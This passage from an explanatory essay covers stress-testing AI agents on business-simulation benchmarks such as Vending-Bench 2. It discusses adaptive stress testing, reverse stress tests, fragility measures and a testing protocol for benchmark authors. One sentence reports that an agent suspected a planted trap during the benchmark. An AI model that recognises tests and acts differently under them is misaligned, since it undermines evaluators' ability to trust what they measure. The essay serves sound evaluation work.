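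*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that researchers already use importance sampling to find rare failures faster. But this method estimates a probability under the distribution the designer chose. It could estimate very precisely that a five-standard-deviation fall has a 1 in 26,000 chance of happening during the run. That estimate is useless if the true distribution is Student's t, which makes the chance 19%.

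In a simpler experiment that avoids this problem, the designer inserts a single fall of 3, 5, 7 or 10 standard deviations, runs the agent several times at each size and notes where it starts to fail. The designer can then calculate how often the agent would fail under different probability distributions, without running it again. An agent that fails only at falls beyond seven standard deviations would go bankrupt in about 8% of 11-year runs under Student's t, 1% under the two-state mixture used earlier and practically never under the normal distribution. These percentages apply only if a single month's fall is enough to bankrupt the agent. A long series of moderately bad months needs a different test.

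### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for such a series automatically. Lee and colleagues developed it for systems that warn pilots of a collision, and it needs surprisingly little access to the simulator:

1. The tester defines a failure and a measure of how close a run came to one. For a company, these could be bankruptcy and the lowest cash balance.
2. A search program chooses a random seed for each time step, and the simulator uses the seed to draw that step's disturbance.
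3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether the system has failed.
4. At the end of the run, the search program receives a reward and uses it to choose better seeds next time.

The reward is:

Σ log p(x_t) + R if the system failed, or Σ log p(x_t) − d if it didn't

Here p(x_t) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t, R is a bonus for finding a failure, and d is the distance from failure. A large enough bonus makes the program look for a failure first and then for a more probable way to reach it. Without the probabilities, the search would report useless cases, such as a pilot who suddenly dives at another aircraft.

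Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near-collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some happened because conflicting messages between the aircraft led all three to receive the same instruction. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

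Other teams have extended the method. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues found more failures, and more probable ones, with their version than with the methods they compared it to. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds more probable failures than the original search technique, and does so more efficiently.

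A variant runs two systems side by side and searches for events that make only one of them fail. Starting from 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system didn't. A search for the reverse case found 39. For business agents, the same method could find conditions under which a benchmark's top-ranked agent goes bankrupt and a lower-ranked one survives.

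Cost is the main obstacle. Each of the two-aircraft searches used 2,000 simulations. Running Vending-Bench 2 that many times would cost about $208,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $1.6 million with GPT-6 Astra, based on the model fees Andon Labs reports for one simulated year. The search also returns to earlier states by replaying the same seeds, which fails if the agent makes different decisions the second time. A feature from Pan and colleagues could solve this by saving the market, the agent's files and the text the agent has seen, so that a tester can continue from the same point in several ways.

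The simulator's noise also affects what the search finds. Suppose a company fails if its losses over a year add up to 12 standard deviations. With Gaussian noise, twelve months of −1 are far more probable than one month of −12 and eleven average ones, so the search would find a slow decline. With Student's t noise, the year with one month of −12 is about 800 times as likely as the slow decline. A search in a simulator with Gaussian noise could therefore miss the most probable way for the real company to fail, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove there is none.

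### Starting from ruin

Reverse stress tests, which banks use, also begin with the failure, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and estimates the loss. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) starts with an unacceptable loss and looks for the combination of shocks that best fits both that loss and the historical links between the risks. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) defines the answer as the most likely scenario in which the loss exceeds a chosen threshold.

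If the shocks are normal and the loss is a weighted sum of them, the answer has a simple formula:

x = L × Ca / (aᵀCa)

L is the ruinous loss, a lists the loss per standard deviation of each shock, and C is the table of correlations between the shocks. Imagine a lender with $13 million in cash. It loses $3 million for every standard deviation by which collections fall and $1 million for every standard deviation by which funding costs rise. The likeliest route to ruin depends heavily on the assumptions:

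| Assumption | Fall in collections | Rise in funding costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, independent | 3.9 standard deviations | 1.3 |
| Normal, correlation of 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Student's t, independent | 4.3 | 0.1 |

Under the correlated normal distribution, the lender should prepare for two problems at once, whereas under independent Student's t distributions, nearly all the danger comes from collections. The lender could therefore draw different conclusions from the same test depending on which tail it assumes, and its records are too short to show which is right.

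*Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (2017) reports that regulators in the United Kingdom and the European Union require banks to do reverse stress tests. It says the method's main advantage is that it finds dangerous scenarios without relying on experts to think of them, although experts still choose which risks to include and how each one causes losses. Despite this requirement, *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) finds few quantitative reverse stress tests of banks' ordinary lending.

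A benchmark designer can start with a much simpler version and ask what could make the simulated company run out of cash next month. Besides a collapse in sales, the causes might include a frozen bank account, a large fraud or an agent that sends all the money to the wrong supplier. None of these needs a formula, and most are missing from the published benchmarks.

### Can a designer simulate a black swan?

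If a black swan is an event that nobody has thought of, as Barth and Schreft use the term, then no event that a designer writes into a program can be one, because the designer has foreseen it. This objection applies to all these methods.

Taleb's own definition of a black swan is less strict. It includes the turkey's slaughter, which surprises the turkey even though the butcher planned it. A designer can likewise plan a supplier's collapse and hide it from the agent. The designer has to leave the event out of the instructions and the published rules, and stop using it once it may have entered a model's training data. Even then, the agent may suspect a trap, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in Vending-Bench 2.

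Taleb himself would put less effort into inventing events. He argues that people should find out how fragile something is instead of trying to forecast what will break it. In 2012 he and economists at the International Monetary Fund proposed a simple measure that compares a shock with a slightly smaller and a slightly larger one:

fragility = [loss(k − h) + loss(k + h)] / 2 − loss(k)

Suppose one company loses $4 million, $6 million and $8 million from shocks of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations. Its fragility is zero because its losses grow in step with the shock. A second company loses $2 million, $6 million and $16 million from the same shocks, so its fragility is $3 million. The second company looks safer in mild conditions, but its losses accelerate as shocks grow. Testers can use this measure without knowing how often such shocks occur or what causes them.

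The physicist Didier Sornette disagrees that extreme events are generally unpredictable. He argues that many of the largest ones, which he calls dragon kings, have special causes, such as feedback that makes investors copy one another. A system with this kind of feedback may show warning signs as it becomes unstable, such as slower recovery from small disturbances.

In the market of value traders and trend followers described earlier, prices return to value more slowly when more traders follow the trend. A small gap between price and value halves in less than one round if 30% of traders follow the trend, but takes nine rounds to halve if 90% do. An agent that notices the slower recovery could reduce its holdings before a crash, and a simulator with such a feedback loop can test whether it does. A simulator that draws crashes independently of everything else can't test this, because no warning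 signs precede them. Warning signs in real markets are much less clear, and an agent that sells at every one may lose more to false alarms than it saves by avoiding crashes.

The two views lead to different tests, and a designer can use both. If a crisis builds up from feedback, the simulator has to model that feedback. For other crises, it makes sense to start from the damage. An unforeseen event has to affect the company in some way, perhaps by taking its cash, stopping its deliveries, blocking its email or confusing the agent about who is in charge. A designer can simulate each of these effects without explaining the cause.

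This still leaves events that designers haven't imagined. Outside critics and real trials like the one in the newsroom can reveal some of them, but nobody can calculate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of.

### A protocol for benchmark authors

A benchmark author could combine the methods as follows:

1. Publish every formula and constant, along with the worst value that each variable can reach.
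2. Run every agent with the same ten or more seeds. Pan and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between models account for 63% of the variation in scores from single runs and 94% with averages of ten, though all their runs share one simulated world.
3. Repeat these runs with fat-tailed shocks that hit several indicators together. Remove any limits that only exist to keep values looking normal, then publish both rankings.
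4. Insert single falls of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 standard deviations, with ten runs for each size, and report where each agent begins to fail.
5. Strengthen, weaken and remove one mechanism at a time, using at least two agents and one hand-written strategy.
6. Search for failures with a cheap scripted agent, then try the most probable ones on the language models.
7. Ask accountants, shopkeepers and fraud investigators to write a set of events. Keep the set secret until the test is over, then publish it and commission a new one.
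8. Next to every average score, print the share of runs that ended in bankruptcy and its confidence interval.

Steps 2 to 4 take 70 runs per agent. At the Vending-Bench 2 prices above, they cost about $7,300 for GPT-6 Sol and $57,000 for GPT-6 Astra, or less if the runs in step 4 start from a saved state. An author who can't afford this for every model would do better to test fewer models than to leave out the extreme conditions.
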